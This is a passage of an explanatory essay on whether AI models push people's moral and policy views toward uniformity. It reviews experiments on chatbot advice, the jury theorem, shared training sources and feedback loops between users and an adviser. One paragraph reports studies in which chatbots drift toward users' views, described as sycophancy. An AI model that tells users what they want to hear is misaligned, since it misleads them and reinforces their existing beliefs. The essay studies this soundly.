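Neither removing the argument (77% and 23%) nor attributing the advice to a human moral advisor made a significant difference, although participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice. They also note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley dilemma, so the result is about how people respond to advice rather than what current models advise.

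The 70% and 27% can be used to work out what uniform advice would do to a population:

| Advice that users receive | Share who approve of pushing | Chance that two users disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears "push" | 70% | 42% |
| Everyone hears "don't push" | 27% | 39% |
| 40% hear "push", 60% hear "don't" | 44% | 49% |

Giving everyone the same advice makes disagreement only a little less likely, but changing that advice reverses the majority view. If people always respond as they did in this experiment, which way a shared adviser pushes its users matters more than the loss of diversity among them. The experiment had no group without advice, so these figures can't be compared with what people would have thought on their own.

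The effects of longer conversations last at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. They had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone, discuss the same dilemmas with one of the versions a week later, and judge them alone again after two more weeks. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separately how strongly each person favored rules and consequences.

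Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups' average inclination toward rules differed by 0.90 standard deviations, and their average inclination toward consequences differed by 0.98. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These results suggest that if every popular assistant argued from the same principle, the population's average could shift toward it, though that could happen without changing how much people differ from one another.

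*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing convergence, though partly by design. Its 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 26 people who had ratings of both kinds, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.7 over two weeks and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, even without a chatbot. The researchers say additional analyses ruled this out, but their control ratings averaged 5.4, already near the middle, and so had little room to drift.

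In these experiments, the researchers chose the direction in which the models tried to move opinion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, without telling the models to persuade anyone. A control group talked to the models about travel. The six models influenced average opinion in very similar ways, which is consistent with the concern that different models move people's views in the same direction.

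However, people's opinions did not become more alike. The standard deviation of their answers rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The increase was statistically significant on its own, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). By contrast, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 in earlier deliberative polls, where randomly chosen citizens received balanced information and discussed the same proposals with one another in small groups.

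Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation, meaning that models tell users what they want to hear. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) offers some support for this. In that study, people debated with chatbots that started from an opposing position. The average gap between person and chatbot shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbots moved toward the people's views, while the people's opinions barely changed. So an assistant may give nearly everyone the same answer to a neutral question but different answers once users reveal what they think. That would reinforce existing disagreements instead of erasing them, and it wouldn't give minority views a better hearing among people who don't already hold them.

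Evidence from ordinary use is mixed too. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyzed real conversations with ChatGPT and found lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions were released, though in some cases diversity increased over time. The concepts in a message also depend on what people use the assistant for, so this is only indirect evidence about their moral views.

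### Agreement as evidence of correctness

If ten models from different companies give the same verdict on a dilemma, one might take this as evidence that the verdict is right. The usual justification for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each of $n$ voters, where $n$ is odd, independently chooses it with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is right is

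$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, the majority in a group of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, the figures are 25% and 2%, so a large group with $p$ below 0.5 is almost certain to be wrong.

The theorem requires competence, and nobody knows how competent models are on contested moral questions, because there are no agreed answers to check them against. Their agreement with people on easy questions doesn't show that they are competent on hard ones, since a model could follow common opinion everywhere and still judge hard cases badly. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which some philosophers deny for at least some moral questions. If they are right, agreement between models can't be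 evidence of correctness on those questions.

Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Models with shared training text and similar post-training are likely to make the same mistakes, which is why Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

A small chance of a shared source can remove most of the value of agreement. Suppose that both answers to a dilemma seem equally likely at first, that each of ten models is right 60% of the time, and that all ten agree. Let $c$ be the probability that all ten are following a single source, such as the same set of essays, which is also right 60% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The odds that their answer is correct are then

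$$\frac{0.6\,c + 0.6^{10}(1-c)}{0.4\,c + 0.4^{10}(1-c)}$$

| Chance of a single shared source | Probability that the unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

The drop is steep because ten independent judges of this quality would all be right only 0.6% of the time. When ten models agree, a shared source becomes the more likely explanation, even if it seemed improbable beforehand. People aren't fully independent either, since they share schools, religions and newspapers, so a human consensus should be discounted similarly.

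Users can weaken independence further by treating an assistant's agreement as outside confirmation of their own views. Qiu and colleagues model a group of one AI adviser and $N-1$ human users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The adviser learns from the users' beliefs, and the users then update on its answer without realizing that it already reflects their own opinions. They become more confident because they count the same evidence twice, the adviser learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

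If $\lambda_1$ is the weight the adviser gives to each user and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each user gives to the adviser, the group becomes confident in a false value whenever

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. An adviser with more users would probably give each one less weight, so a large user base doesn't guarantee this outcome. Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 users with a small GPT model, and the users' initially divided opinions became tightly clustered. But those users all ran on the same model, so they may have been far more alike than real people are.

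### Whether convergence could reflect better reasoning

Defenders of the models can reply that answers sometimes agree because they are correct. Mathematicians who read the same proof agree because the proof is valid, and their shared training doesn't make that agreement suspect. Models are trained on more moral arguments than any person has read, and they have no personal stake in a stranger's dilemma. Their answers may converge because they account for the relevant considerations better than people's answers do.

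Uniform answers alone can't support this reply, because one-sided training can produce them on either side of a question, as it did in experiments by Dierking and colleagues. The two sides can't both be right, so a model giving the same verdict consistently is little evidence that the verdict is correct.

Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish good reasoning from shared influence:

- Researchers could train models on texts with little overlap and have different teams choose the example answers and rewards. If the models still reached the same verdicts, a shared source would be a less plausible explanation.
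- They could change one detail of a dilemma at a time. A verdict that rests on reasons should change when a morally important fact changes, and stay the same when only the wording or the order of the options does.
- They could test whether models that start with different verdicts come to agree after exchanging arguments, and whether a bad argument moves them as easily as a good one.
- They could train a model only on texts from before a major moral change, such as the abolition of slavery, and see whether it reaches the later view from the arguments available at the time.

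Existing results don't settle the question. Reasoning before answering had no clear effect on agreement in Madur's experiment. It made the errors of Kohli's models more closely related, so reasoning can also lead models to the same mistakes.

The best evidence for the reply comes from *DeliberationBench*. After people discussed policies with a model, their average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of citizens in the deliberative polls. Conversations about travel had no such effect. This suggests the models passed on considerations that also persuade people who have time to hear several sides. But Hewitt and colleagues caution that the two kinds of discussion may change minds in different ways. Half of their twelve topics also concerned chatbots. Repeating the comparison with moral dilemmas would test the reply more directly, especially on questions where models and most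 people disagree.
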